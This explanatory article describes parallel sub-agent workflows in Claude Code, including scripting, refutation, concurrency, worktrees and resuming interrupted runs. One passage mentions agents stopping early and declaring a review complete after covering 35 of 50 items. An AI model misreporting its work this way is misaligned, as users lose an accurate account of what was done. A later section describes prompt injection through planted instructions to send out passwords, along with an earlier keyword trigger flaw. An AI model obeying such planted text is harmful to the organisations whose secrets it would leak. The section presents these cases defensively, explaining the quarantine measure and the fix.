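# Dynamic workflows of parallel AI sub-agents that check and refute each other

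## What a dynamic workflow is and where it came from

A dynamic workflow lets an AI model take on a job too large for a single run. The model writes a short program for that job. The program starts many more runs of the model in parallel, passes their results to other runs for checking, and combines the results that pass into one answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the feature under this name on 28 May 2026 in Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. Early users used it to search large bodies of code for bugs, carry out security audits, and move software from one programming language to another. Anthropic also uses it for research across many sources.

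### The parts, and one run in outline

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The user's instructions, the files the model has opened, the output of commands and the model's own earlier reasoning all share this space. The software around the model, such as Claude Code, is called a harness. It gives the model tools like a file editor or web search, splits up the work and determines when the work is finished. An agent is a model that acts inside a harness over many steps. A sub-agent is a separate run of a model that does one piece of a larger job, with its own instructions and context window.

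The orchestrator decides which sub-agents run, what instructions they get and what happens to their results. It can be a model or an ordinary program, and Anthropic uses this difference in its documentation to distinguish workflows from older arrangements. When Claude delegates to sub-agents in the ordinary way, Claude is the orchestrator. It chooses turn by turn what to start next, and every result enters a context window. In a workflow, a script holds the loops, branches and intermediate results, and Claude's context receives only the final answer.

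A company might want to find every place in its web service where a user can change data without a permission check. An engineer states the goal in plain English. Claude writes a script with several phases, which Claude Code normally asks the engineer to approve. The script then starts, say, one sub-agent for each of 200 files and tells each to report any missing check and its exact location. Starting many sub-agents at once is called a fan-out. In the next phase, each report goes to a verifier, a sub-agent asked whether the report is right, or to a refuter, a sub-agent told to assume the report is wrong and find out why. A refuter might discover that the permission check is in a file the first agent never opened. The script discards the reports that fail, may send newly noticed problems through another round, and gives the remaining reports to a final agent, which merges duplicates and writes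 the summary.

### "Until the answers converge"

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* summarized all this in one sentence. Several agents work on the problem separately, each from its own angle, a second group tries to refute their findings, and the cycle repeats "until the answers converge". The company said this loop achieves results that a single pass cannot. It described runs with tens to hundreds of parallel sub-agents, and its main example was the translation of Bun, a widely used JavaScript runtime, from the language Zig into Rust.

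The announcement does not define what it means for a workflow to converge. A workflow might stop because several agents have given the same answer, because the refuters could not refute any remaining claim, because another round turned up nothing new, or because a test that does not rely on any model's judgement has passed. These are very different grounds for believing a result. A round might find no new bugs because none are left, or because every agent overlooked the same ones. Whether a test suite passes does not depend on what the agents think of the code. The announcement also does not specify how many rounds a run may take or what the user receives if the answers never converge.

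The announcement also loosely describes the agents' angles as "independent". Sub-agents in a fan-out start without seeing one another's work, so their contexts are separate. But by default they all run on the same model as the user's session, so they share any blind spots from its training.

Anthropic's later guidance includes several stopping rules. One sample workflow that Anthropic documents repairs code until a checker passes or progress stalls, and another searches in rounds until a round finds nothing new. In practice, then, "converge" means whatever stopping rule Claude wrote into the script for that job. Users need to know which rule it was to judge how far to trust the final answer, and they can open the script in Claude Code to check.

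### Why split the work at all

Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria of the Claude Code team, explained the reasoning behind the design five days after the launch. Claude Code ordinarily plans and executes in the same context window. Shihipar and Bidasaria write that this is highly effective for many programming tasks, but that the longer Claude works on a complex task in one window, the more prone it becomes to three failures.

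One is "agentic laziness", or stopping early, as when Claude gets through 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the review done. Another is "self-preferential bias", a tendency to favour its own findings, especially when the user asks it to judge them. The last is "goal drift". When a session outgrows the context window, the harness replaces earlier material with a summary, a step known as compaction. Every summary loses some detail, which may include an unusual requirement or an instruction to leave part of the system alone.

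The proposed solution is to use separate sub-agents with narrow goals, which is meant to help in three ways. A script that loops over 50 items starts an agent for each one, so it doesn't stop after 35. A checking agent starts with a fresh context, so it isn't reviewing its own earlier argument. The original goal stays in the script, where repeated summaries can't change it.

However, this diagnosis comes from the product's own developer, and the article does not measure how often the three failures occur or how far workflows reduce them. Other evidence supports parts of it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for a rival tool, attributes two problems to long sessions: "context pollution", where noisy output buries useful information, and "context rot", where performance declines as less relevant detail accumulates. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*,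 found that sub-agents help when, among other conditions, a single agent stops checking its work too early. The remedy for self-preference looks the least certain of the three. A checker with a fresh context has no earlier argument to defend, but if it is another copy of the same model, it keeps any preference that comes from training.

### Fixed and dynamic workflows

Developers could already coordinate several copies of Claude by writing the coordinating code themselves, which Anthropic calls a static workflow. Its author has to anticipate every case it will handle, so it tends to be generic. Claude writes a dynamic workflow for a single job, so it needs to fit only that job. To investigate why sales fell in March, for example, Claude might give separate agents separate bodies of evidence and have each propose an explanation. That structure would be useless for renaming a component across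 a code base. Anthropic says dynamic workflows became possible once its models, at that point Claude Opus 4.8, could write a suitable harness on their own. A disadvantage is that a dynamic workflow may run for the first time on the job that matters, whereas a team can test a static one for months before relying on it.

The word "dynamic" refers to how the plan is made. Once Claude has written the script, it runs as written, and a user can save it and rerun it as a command. By then the workflow is mostly the same as a static one.

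Shihipar and Bidasaria list six patterns that Claude may use and combine:

- Classify-and-act: an agent determines what kind of task has arrived, and the script routes it accordingly. A classifier can also come at the end, to determine the output.
- Fan-out-and-synthesize: the script splits a job into many small steps, runs an agent on each, waits for all of them and merges the results.
- Adversarial verification: for every agent that produces something, another agent checks the output against a set of criteria.
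- Generate-and-filter: agents produce many ideas, and the workflow removes duplicates and keeps only those that pass a test or meet the criteria.
- Tournament: several agents attempt the same task in different ways, and judging agents compare the attempts two at a time until one is left.
- Loop until done: the script keeps starting agents until it meets a stopping condition, which suits work of unknown size.

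The launch announcement describes a loop that combines a fan-out with adversarial verification, but Claude doesn't have to include all of these parts. A script that fans out and merges the results without checking them is also a dynamic workflow, so calling something a dynamic workflow doesn't mean that any agent tried to refute its answer.

### Older parts

Most parts of a dynamic workflow predate 2026. The simplest is majority voting, which means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Google researchers published this in 2022 as self-consistency, and it is the source of the idea that agreement among separate runs is a sign of correctness. In multi-agent debate, which researchers at MIT and Google proposed in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. The division of labour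 comes from research systems with a lead agent. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) cites one such system as an example of the company's own use of sub-agents. Its lead agent plans an investigation, sends sub-agents to search in parallel and writes up what they find. Dynamic workflows combine these methods and move the coordination from the lead agent's context into a program that the model writes.

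### Later status, and versions from other organisations

Anthropic (2026) labelled the feature a research preview in its release notes for the last week of May. Anthropic has since made it generally available, and as of late 2026 every paid Claude plan includes it, though subscribers to Pro, the cheapest plan, have to switch it on. In October, Anthropic added it to Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers; Digital Matters' *Dynamic Workflows in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) dates the beta to the 9th. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the guide to that service, an agent there decides when to start a workflow, without an approval step. A developer can instruct the agent to describe its plan and wait, but nothing enforces the instruction.

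*Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a test that Anthropic presented with the October release. The company hid 70 bugs in a code base of 116,000 lines. A single agent found between 14 and 27 of them per run, while a dynamic workflow consistently found 66. The gap is large, but this was a vendor's demonstration on planted bugs, and the task splits easily into pieces. A workflow that reads the code many times should also find more than one agent reading it once, and the report does not give the cost of either approach.

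Less than two weeks later, Anthropic was advising business customers to use fewer sub-agents in many of their products. In its comparisons across several companies, one agent with well-organised instructions often did better than a group of specialists, at lower cost and with less delay. The advice applied mainly to planners, routers and subject specialists. Anthropic still recommended sub-agents for verification and parallel work, the two jobs they do in a dynamic workflow.

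OpenAI's nearest equivalent is in Codex, its programming agent. Sub-agents in Codex left preview on 16 March 2026, more than two months before Anthropic's launch (Willison, 2026, *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*). OpenAI's upgrade, Multi-Agent v2, came seven days after dynamic workflows (Vaughan, 2026, *The Parallel Subagent Race*). By July OpenAI was also testing a version for outside developers, in which a root model starts a tree of sub-agents on OpenAI's servers and exchanges messages with them (Vaughan, 2026, *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta*). In Anthropic's terms this is delegation, because the model stays in charge and no script holds the plan. The closest thing to a scripted fan-out is an experimental Codex tool that reads a table, starts one sub-agent per row and collects the results in a new table (OpenAI, *Subagents*).

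GitHub, the code-hosting company, also adopted the name. GitHub's *Dynamic workflows in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a public preview on 1 October. It describes a dynamic workflow as a program that combines automated steps with the work of agents. Either Copilot, GitHub's assistant, or a person can write the program, and GitHub stresses that the same steps run every time. Much of this would count as static in Anthropic's terms. In one of GitHub's examples, the workflow asks two models whether an old review comment still matters and reports the comment only if both answers are yes.

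Nous Research, a developer of open AI models, built its version into Hermes Agent and calls it an answer to Claude Code's. In Teknium's *Dynamic Workflow*, the instructions that Hermes loads for such jobs, two to four agents attempt the same question from different angles, and then refuters try to break their claims. Any new claims the refuters raise go through refutation too. The process converges when a round produces no new surviving claims, a definition that Anthropic's announcement lacks. To limit the cost, the instructions cap the process at three rounds, so a Hermes run can end with its claims still unsettled.

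## How one goal becomes a plan written as code

Any system that spreads one job over many agents needs a plan that records which pieces exist, which are done and what comes next. A dynamic workflow keeps this plan in a script rather than in a model's context window, which makes the steps more certain to happen but harder to change along the way.

### Plan in context, plan in code

Suppose an engineer asks Claude why a website has become slow. If Claude keeps the plan in its context window, it might send one sub-agent to read the server logs and another to read recent code changes. If the logs point to the database, Claude can drop the second inquiry and send three more agents to look at database queries, without anyone having to foresee this change. But Claude can also get each of these decisions wrong. In Anthropic's tutorial *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Tuggle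 and Chan (2026) point out that nothing guarantees that a model in charge delegates every piece, combines the results or verifies anything. The model may skip an instruction such as "Double-check your findings" when the context window fills up.

A script does guarantee these steps. If it starts a verifier after each reader, the verifiers run without relying on a model to request them. A script can also branch on a result, for example by searching the test folder when a reader finds nothing. But Claude has to write each branch in advance, so the workflow can respond only to results that Claude anticipated. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026), which describes a workflow engine, compares the two approaches to an interpreter, which works through a program one step at a time, and a compiler, which translates the whole program before it runs.

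Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a model should never control loops, branches and stopping rules when the structure of a task is known. Their example is a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each and produces a report. A three-line loop in code fetches all eight, whereas a model running the loop may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A better model makes fewer errors per decision, but the chance of an error-free run still shrinks as decisions accumulate. At 99% accuracy per decision, 50 independent decisions are all correct only about 61% of the time. This calculation somewhat understates the model's reliability, because a model can often notice and repair a mistake. Qi and colleagues also accept that exploratory work without a known structure may go better with a model in charge.

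*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) tested this choice by having three models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language. The prompts and tools stayed the same, and only control of the steps changed, between a fixed pipeline and the model. Under fixed control, the translations passed slightly more of the tests on average (96.1 to 96.9%, depending on the model, against 95.8 to 96.4%), and the worst runs were less bad. Under model control, more runs passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The clearest difference was that model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. The advantages of fixed control may not carry over to dynamic workflows, because people designed the pipeline in this test for a task they knew well, while a dynamic workflow depends on a script that a model wrote minutes earlier.

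Planning everything in advance seems harder for models than choosing the next step. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models both ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct complete plan 64% of the time, but chose correct next actions 77% of the time when it could see earlier results. GPT-5 scored 75% and 77% respectively, and all 12 models did worse on complete plans. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because a long plan has more places to go wrong than a single step. These models are at least a year old, and another model did the grading.

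Claude can recover some flexibility by looking at the material before it writes a script and by reading the result of one workflow before it writes the next. Anthropic describes requests that turn into three workflows in a row, one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. In the port of Bun, the first workflow worked out how long each piece of data has to stay valid in Rust, and the next wrote the files.

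### What the script is made of

The script is ordinary JavaScript with a few extra functions. The basic one is `agent()`, which starts a sub-agent and returns its answer. The sub-agent's context window contains only the prompt the script passes to it, so the user's original request is missing unless the script includes it. The call can also specify a model and a schema.

A schema describes the form the answer must take, such as a list of problems with a line number and a reason for each. Without one, the sub-agent returns prose, which a program can't reliably sort or count. Claude Code checks each answer against the schema, and the call fails if the sub-agent hasn't produced a valid answer after five attempts. This checks only the answer's form, so a verifier that returns "confirmed" in the right field passes even if the claim is false.

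Two functions run many agents at once. `parallel()` starts a batch and waits for all of them, which suits a step that needs every result, such as removing duplicates. `pipeline()` moves each item through a series of stages separately, so a verifier can start on one file while a reader is still reading another. Between these calls, plain code filters, counts, merges and repeats, exactly and without using tokens. Only the sub-agents can open files or run commands, not the script. Anthropic also blocks the clock and random numbers inside the script, so that an interrupted run makes the same calls when it resumes.

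The search for missing permission checks from the previous section could look like this in simplified form:

```
byRoute, byWrite = parallel(
    agent("List the files that define web routes", schema: fileList),
    agent("List the files that write to the database", schema: fileList))
if byRoute or byWrite is null: return "The file search failed"
files = union(byRoute, byWrite)

results = pipeline(files,
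    file   -> agent("Find code in {file} that changes data
                     without a permission check", schema: problemList),
    report -> agent("Assume these problems are not real.
                     Look for the missing check elsewhere: {report}",
                    schema: survivingProblems))

unchecked = the files whose result is null
return { problems: removeDuplicates(results), unchecked }
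```

Two agents look for relevant files in different ways, because a file that neither lists will never be read. The script waits for both lists before it merges them. Each file then goes through a reader and a refuter without waiting for the other files.

The line about unchecked files is there because a sub-agent's failure can otherwise go unnoticed. When a sub-agent in a pipeline fails permanently, its place in the results holds an empty value, `null`. The sample script in Anthropic's documentation discards these values. This keeps later steps from breaking, but it also removes the only sign that a file went unread, so the user could assume the file had no problems. In Anthropic's built-in research workflow, by contrast, the final report lists any claim the verifiers couldn't check as unverified.

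### The OrbitCart fact-check

Tuggle and Chan work through a complete example in which the founders of OrbitCart, a fictional online shop for cycling gear, have drafted an investor update with ten numbered claims. Four source files hold the facts: monthly sales, a customer survey, a site reliability report and a collection of press mentions. Tuggle and Chan planted six problems in the draft.

| Claim in the draft | Evidence in the source files | Answer key |
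|---|---|---|
| 1. Second-quarter revenue of $4.8M, up 42% | $4.61M, up 28% | Contradicted |
| 2. Over 38,000 orders | 38,400 orders | Supported |
| 3. Active customers grew to 12,400 | 12,400, with no earlier figure | Supported |
| 4. Net Promoter Score (a measure of customer loyalty) of 71 | 62 | Contradicted |
| 5. 99.99% uptime | 99.71%, with a six-hour incident in May | Contradicted |
| 6. A magazine called it "the fastest-growing cycling retailer" in North America | "one of the fastest-growing online cycling retailers" | Contradicted |
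| 7. The June flash sale was the biggest sales day ever | None | Unverifiable |
| 8. Support resolves problems in under 4 hours | None | Unverifiable |
| 9. Three new product categories this quarter | An article from June: "recently expanded" into three | Supported |
| 10. No customer data lost in a "brief" May interruption | No data lost | Supported |

The prompt sets out four stages. One agent extracts the ten claims. Ten verifiers work in parallel, one per claim. Each reads the source files and returns "confirmed", "contradicted" or "unverifiable". It must quote the lines it relied on. Every "confirmed" verdict goes to a refuter (Tuggle and Chan call it a skeptic), which rereads the cited source and tries to show it doesn't support the claim. A final agent compiles a table of verdicts and a list of what to fix.

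Claude looked through the files and wrote a 152-line script. The run took 2.5 minutes and cost $3.29 with Claude Sonnet 5. If the verifiers confirm exactly the four supported claims, this design needs 16 sub-agents: the extractor, ten verifiers, four refuters and the reporter.

People did most of the planning here. Their prompt specified the stages, the unit of work and the possible verdicts, and even that the extractor should treat a line with two figures as one claim. Claude turned this outline into a working program. Tuggle and Chan recommend such prompts because users get the structure they describe. The example therefore shows little about how well Claude splits up a vague goal. Tuggle and Chan also say the structure helped catch subtle errors like the one in claim 6, which a single rushed agent often misses, but they don't report running a single agent on the same draft.

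The prompt also sends refuters only the confirmations, whereas Tuggle and Chan's outline of the workflow has a skeptic challenge every verdict. Suppose the verifier for claim 2 adds up the monthly orders incorrectly, gets 37,400 and returns "contradicted". No refuter checks the sum, so the final report lists a correct figure as an error for the founders to fix. If a verifier overlooks the relevant line and returns "unverifiable", that verdict also goes unchallenged.

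Tuggle and Chan defend strictness because an unnecessary flag takes a minute of human review, whereas a false claim that slips through damages the company's credibility with investors. That is reasonable for ten claims. In a security audit with thousands of reports, false alarms could use up most of the reviewers' time, so the script should challenge reports of problems instead. The refuter in the permission-check example above does this, and a verdict that a file is fine goes unchallenged.

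The refuters may also reject claims that the answer key counts as supported. Tuggle and Chan warn that this tends to happen with claims 3, 9 and 10. For example, the survey confirms 12,400 customers, but no source gives an earlier number to show that the customer base "grew". They accept either outcome for these claims, so the answer key can't be used to measure false alarms on three of the four supported claims. The prompt makes this worse by changing every successfully refuted verdict to "contradicted". If the evidence for claim 3 is incomplete, the accurate label is "unverifiable", but the report will use "contradicted", which means that a source conflicts with the claim.

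### How a split goes wrong

The simplest way for a plan to fail is by leaving something out. If the list of files is incomplete, nothing prompts later agents to look beyond it, and a verifier can judge only the reports it receives. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the three best models left out a required subtask in 3 to 7% of complete plans and violated an explicit constraint in 16 to 24%. Omitting a constraint is especially damaging in a workflow because a sub-agent can't follow a constraint it never receives.

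Overlapping pieces and hidden dependencies cause trouble even when every agent does its own part correctly. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small change to Django, a framework for building websites. The goal was to remove an outdated argument from a component called Signal. One agent edited Signal, and then three agents in parallel updated the code that used it. The plan treated their areas as separate, but two of the agents changed the same test file. Debugging code in one area also relied on data that the first agent had deleted. Every sub-agent finished successfully, and only the final tests on the merged code revealed the dependency.

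People had written that plan, so models aren't alone in missing such links. The parallel plan was about 40% faster than doing the steps one after another, but it produced faulty code, while the sequential plan avoided the errors. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan to a model and asked it to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan worked and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. A failed run may therefore help to repair a plan, provided tests expose the failure. In two other tasks, where the bug report gave less guidance about the cause, every planner produced a defective plan. One planner was Claude Opus 4.8, the model with which Anthropic launched dynamic workflows.

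A piece may also come with poor instructions. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) inserted faults into a chain of arithmetic steps carried out by Claude. When an instruction was made ambiguous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final result in 9 of 30 trials. When sub-agent outputs were made to conflict, it never did. Retrying didn't help, because the fault was still there on the next attempt. The experiment is small and artificial, but a workflow that restarts a stalled agent with the same prompt also leaves any fault in that prompt in place.

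The hardest mistake to catch is a misread goal. Suppose the engineer wants to find every unprotected way to change data, but Claude takes this to mean only changes made by logged-in users. All 200 readers then ignore anonymous visitors. The refuters only test whether the reported problems are real, so even if they are right every time, the final report will miss the problems that involve anonymous visitors. No agent compares the script with the engineer's request unless Claude adds one for that purpose and gives it the request in the engineer's own words.

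In tests by Sun and colleagues, the best three models misread the goal in about 1% of complete plans or less. But real requests are often vaguer than benchmark questions, and models tend to make a plan even when a request is unclear. When Sun and colleagues removed necessary information from a task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised it as unsolvable only 19% of the time, and GPT-5 40%. Claude Code can show the script before it runs, which gives the user one early chance to notice a misread goal.

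Estimates of how much these errors matter vary widely. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) traced failures in several multi-agent systems to the responsible agent and attributed 18 to 29% of them to planners or orchestrators. In *Multi²* (2026), bad sub-goals accounted for 2 of 54 failures in one set of simulated household tasks and 4 of 68 in another. Household chores have fairly obvious steps, so a planner has less room for error there than in a large code base.

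When the plan is written as code, these errors repeat. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes an agent that delegated testing before it had created the code branch to be tested, and never tried again. A model deciding turn by turn might make that mistake in one run and avoid it in the next, but a script with the steps in the wrong order makes it every time, for every item. The error then does more damage but is also easier to find and fix. According to *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), automatically checking the inputs and outputs of each step can reveal a missing dependency, but a job split too finely or too coarsely needs a new plan.

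### Plans that grow during the run

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves parts of the plan open until the relevant results are in. It uses a hierarchical task network, a planning method much older than language models that arranges a job as a tree of tasks and records which tasks must wait for others. A planner model either passes a task on for execution or splits it into at most four smaller ones. The system checks that each split covers the whole parent task and contains no circular dependencies. A task that depends on another stays unsplit until the earlier result arrives. Each task at the bottom of the tree gets its own orchestrator, which sends out researchers and verifiers. If the whole plan fails, the planner can build a second one using the evidence gathered so far.

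In one test question, the system had to identify an author of a 1993 role-playing supplement who had also written a children's book from 2015. It first found the supplement's four authors, then created a task to check which of them had written the book. A version that planned everything beforehand had to search separately for children's authors with a background in role-playing games, then compare them with the supplement's authors. Both versions found the right answer, but the first used 15 worker agents and the second used 20.

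HTN-Orchestrate correctly answered 89.7% of the questions in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web research questions. Using the same underlying model, a team with one main agent directing parallel sub-agents reached 87.3%, and a single agent reached 73.9%. HTN-Orchestrate's lead over the agent team was larger on a set of physics research problems, where it scored 46.0 points and the team scored 35.8.

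It is less clear that delaying the plan helped. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, the full system got 184 right and the version that planned everything beforehand got 181. The full system answered eight questions that the other version missed and missed five that it got right, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Planning beforehand took longer, with a median of 30 minutes per question instead of 25. Even that version could rebuild a failed plan and let local orchestrators adapt, so it was more flexible than a typical script. The result is mildly reassuring for dynamic workflows, at least for web research, because they may keep most of their benefit when a model decides early how to divide the work.

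### Orchestrators trained for the job

Another approach is to train a model to divide and assign work. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes ParaManager, built from a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. ParaManager works in up to 12 rounds. In each round, it can make up to four parallel calls to larger models or to tools such as a Python interpreter, and it reads the results before planning the next round. It keeps the plan in its context instead of in a script, so it has to rely on training for the reliability that code would provide.

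In training, ParaManager first imitated 4,470 successful runs, including some that had recovered from a tool failure. It then practised on 3,742 mathematics problems. The reward for each attempt had four parts with the same maximum: a correct answer, correctly formatted calls, variety and parallelism, and economy. This balance is odd because ParaManager could get credit for using several tools in parallel even if the extra calls contributed nothing.

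ParaManager averaged 70.5% across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The best result from a single larger model, with a majority vote over eight answers, was 66.9%. Imitation alone produced 63.4%, so the practice stage added about seven points. A version that could make only one call at a time scored 66.5%. On mathematics, ParaManager also did well when Yuan and colleagues replaced the models under it with larger, unfamiliar ones, though its lead over the best majority vote was then under two points. On the programming benchmarks, it had no clear advantage over simpler methods, which limits what the result implies for a tool like Claude Code.

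Yuan and colleagues also restricted ParaManager to a single worker model, which lowered its average to 65.5%. Much of its advantage therefore came from having different models to choose from. A dynamic workflow lacks this advantage unless its script assigns different models to different sub-agents.

Other groups have trained orchestrators too. Deng and colleagues mention Conductor and MAS-Orchestra, which use reinforcement learning to learn how to make orchestration decisions. These are closer to Claude's scripts because they settle the structure before the work begins or independently of its results. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a main agent stays in charge and starts parallel sub-agents as the work proceeds.

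## How many sub-agents run at once

Anthropic's launch announcement described runs with tens to hundreds of parallel sub-agents. By default, at most 16 run at once, and the others wait in a queue. The way a script arranges this waiting affects how long the run takes, but its handling of sub-agents that never finish matters more, because a report can look complete even if some of the work was never done.

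### Queueing and limits

Suppose the search for missing permission checks covers 200 files. When the script reaches the fan-out, Claude Code starts one reader and holds the next ones back for up to five seconds, so that they can reuse the model's processing of the standard instructions all readers share. Fifteen more readers then start, and each time one finishes, another starts on the next file in the queue. If every reader takes two minutes, the 200 files need 13 rounds, or 26 minutes.

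The limit of 16 protects the user's computer. The model runs on remote servers, but sub-agents open files and run commands locally, so Claude Code allows fewer at once on a machine with few processor cores. In July 2026, Tuggle and Chan gave 16 as a fixed maximum. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can now choose any number from 1 to 256. At 64, the same 200 files would need four rounds, or eight minutes, if the machine can handle that many sub-agents without slowing down. Shihipar and Bidasaria suggest telling sub-agents to avoid resource-intensive commands so that more of them can run at once.

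A single run can start at most 1,000 sub-agents, which stops a faulty loop from running indefinitely. The permission-check script uses two sub-agents to list the files and then two more per file, so one run can cover at most 499 files. For a larger code base, Claude has to give each sub-agent several files or divide the job among several runs. Claude Code also returns an error for any fan-out over more than 4,096 items, rather than processing the first 4,096 and silently dropping the rest.

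Most runs probably stay far below these limits. Claude now aims for fewer than 10 sub-agents by default, or fewer than 5 on the Pro plan, unless the prompt calls for more. Earlier versions had no such target. If a run schedules more than 25 sub-agents, Claude Code shows a warning but lets the run continue. Sub-agents that Claude starts without a script have a separate limit. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) gives the default as 20 at once.

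### Batches and pipelines

The choice between `parallel()` and `pipeline()` determines how much time sub-agents spend waiting for one another. In this example, four files each need a reader and then a refuter, and there are enough free slots for all of them. Times are in minutes.

| File | Reader takes | Refuter takes | Finished at, in batches | Finished at, in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
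| B | 3 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 14 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

With two calls to `parallel()`, the script starts all four readers and waits for the whole batch. Three readers finish within three minutes, but no refuter can start until the reader of file D finishes at minute 10. The job ends at minute 15. With `pipeline()`, the refuter for file A starts at minute 2, and the job ends at minute 12.

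Two batches take as long as the slowest reader plus the slowest refuter, even if these worked on different files. A pipeline takes only as long as the slowest file needs for both stages, so it saves no time when the same file is slowest at both. With two stages and enough slots, it can at most halve the time. When there is a queue, batches also leave 15 slots empty while the last reader finishes, although refuters could be using them.

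A stalled sub-agent can hold up a batch for much longer. If its output stops for long enough, Claude Code restarts it with the same prompt, up to five times. The script can set how long to wait, and one example in Anthropic's documentation uses 30 minutes. With that setting, a batch could wait three hours for a sub-agent that never produces output. Since early December 2026, Claude has been able to stop one sub-agent of a workflow while the others continue, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Users could already stop one by hand. Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode*, a guide to programming a small orchestrator, sets a ten-minute limit on each request to the model, so a dropped connection affects one sub-agent instead of stalling the run.

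### Separate contexts, shared files

Sub-agents have separate context windows, which keep one's reasoning out of another's, but by default they all work in the same folder as the user's session. This is harmless as long as they only read. If two of them open the same file and each writes back a complete new version, the later version erases the earlier change. Even when they edit different files, one may run the tests while another is halfway through a change, see them fail, and look for a bug in its own code that isn't there.

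The version-control system Git can create worktrees, which are additional working copies of a project, usually each on its own branch. A workflow script can give each sub-agent its own worktree, so that it can edit and test without touching the others' files. For large migrations, Shihipar and Bidasaria recommend that one sub-agent make each fix in a worktree and another review it before the workflow merges the fixes.

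Worktrees isolate sub-agents only partly, though Pi Superagents' *Worktree Isolation Reference*, the documentation for another agent tool, says they give "perfect isolation". Worktrees of one project share git's internal records. Until a fix in December, starting several isolated sub-agents at once in Claude Code sometimes failed with an error about these records, and sub-agents in the port of Bun also interfered with each other when using git. Sub-agents also share the machine's processor and any test database they all connect to.

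Worktrees also postpone some conflicts until the merge. If two sub-agents change the same lines, git reports a conflict, which is better than losing one change unnoticed. But git compares only text. In the Django example from the previous section, one agent deleted data that other code relied on. Such changes can merge without a conflict and still break the program.

A restarted sub-agent can even conflict with its own earlier attempt. Claude Code keeps the stalled attempt's file changes, but the new attempt has no record of what the stalled one did. For example, if the task is to convert prices from euros to cents and the stalled attempt has already multiplied half of them by 100, the new attempt might multiply those prices again.

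### Quarantine for untrusted text

A model may follow instructions planted in the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, in a workflow that sorts public bug reports, a report might contain an instruction to send the company's passwords to an outside address. Shihipar and Bidasaria recommend a quarantine, which bars agents that read untrusted public content from taking high-privilege actions. Other agents act on the information that the readers extract.

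In a quarantined workflow, the sub-agent that reads a bug report might have no tools for changing files or sending messages. It returns only the affected component and a severity from 1 to 5. Another sub-agent, which can change code, receives these two values and never opens the report.

The protection depends on what the reader can pass on. If the schema allows a written summary, the summary can include the malicious instruction. Fixed categories and numbers give an attacker much less room, though the attacker can still exaggerate a bug's severity. They also leave out details that an agent may need to fix the bug, so a stricter quarantine makes the workflow less useful.

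Claude Code doesn't automatically quarantine sub-agents that read outside text. They follow the permission rules of the user's session, so they can do whatever the other sub-agents can unless someone restricts them. In auto mode, a classifier reviews sub-agents' actions. It doesn't treat a prompt from the script as a request from the user, so any stranger's text the script has pasted into that prompt doesn't count as the user's authorisation. Before version 2.1.210, a pull request comment that reached the session could start a workflow if it contained the keyword `ultracode`. Anthropic has since limited the keyword to prompts that a person enters.

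### Resuming an interrupted run

Claude Code saves each sub-agent's result during a run. If the user stops the run and resumes it later, the script starts again from the top, and Claude Code replays the sub-agents in the order they originally started. If a sub-agent finished last time and its prompt hasn't changed, the script gets the saved result without a new call to the model. When Claude Code reaches the first sub-agent that failed or has a changed prompt, it runs that sub-agent and all later ones again.

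This is why the script may not use the clock or random numbers. Suppose its first prompt asked for a summary of errors "in the hour before 14:05", with the time taken from the clock. If the user resumed at 15:30, the prompt would change, and Claude Code would redo the entire run. A script that chose 50 files at random would have the same problem. The user can instead pass in a time at the start, which stays the same on replay.

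One failure can therefore force many sub-agents to run again. If a script starts sub-agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, resuming reuses A's result but reruns B, C and D, even if C and D had finished. In a fan-out over 200 files, a failure on the third file means rerunning 198 sub-agents, while a failure on the last means rerunning one. Stopping a single sub-agent by hand counts as a failure, but stopping the whole run doesn't. Rerunning finished sub-agents can be useful because sub-agents can affect one another through shared files, which comparing prompts wouldn't detect, though it seems wasteful when their tasks are unrelated.

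In a pipeline, each refuter starts when its reader finishes, so the order in which sub-agents start can vary. This is probably why, before version 2.1.305, resuming an unedited script could rerun finished sub-agents if each item went through more than one sub-agent.

Saved answers can also be out of date. If the engineer fixes a file before resuming the run, the replayed report still describes the old version. Wrong answers are also replayed unchanged, so resuming a run doesn't provide a second opinion.

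### Work that goes missing

A sub-agent fails permanently if the user stops it, if the connection to the model breaks and can't be restored, or if all six attempts stall. Anthropic's safeguards against misuse can also stop a sub-agent. Since November, Anthropic (2026) has instructed Claude in such cases to retry with a narrower prompt or inform the user, instead of doing the work itself.

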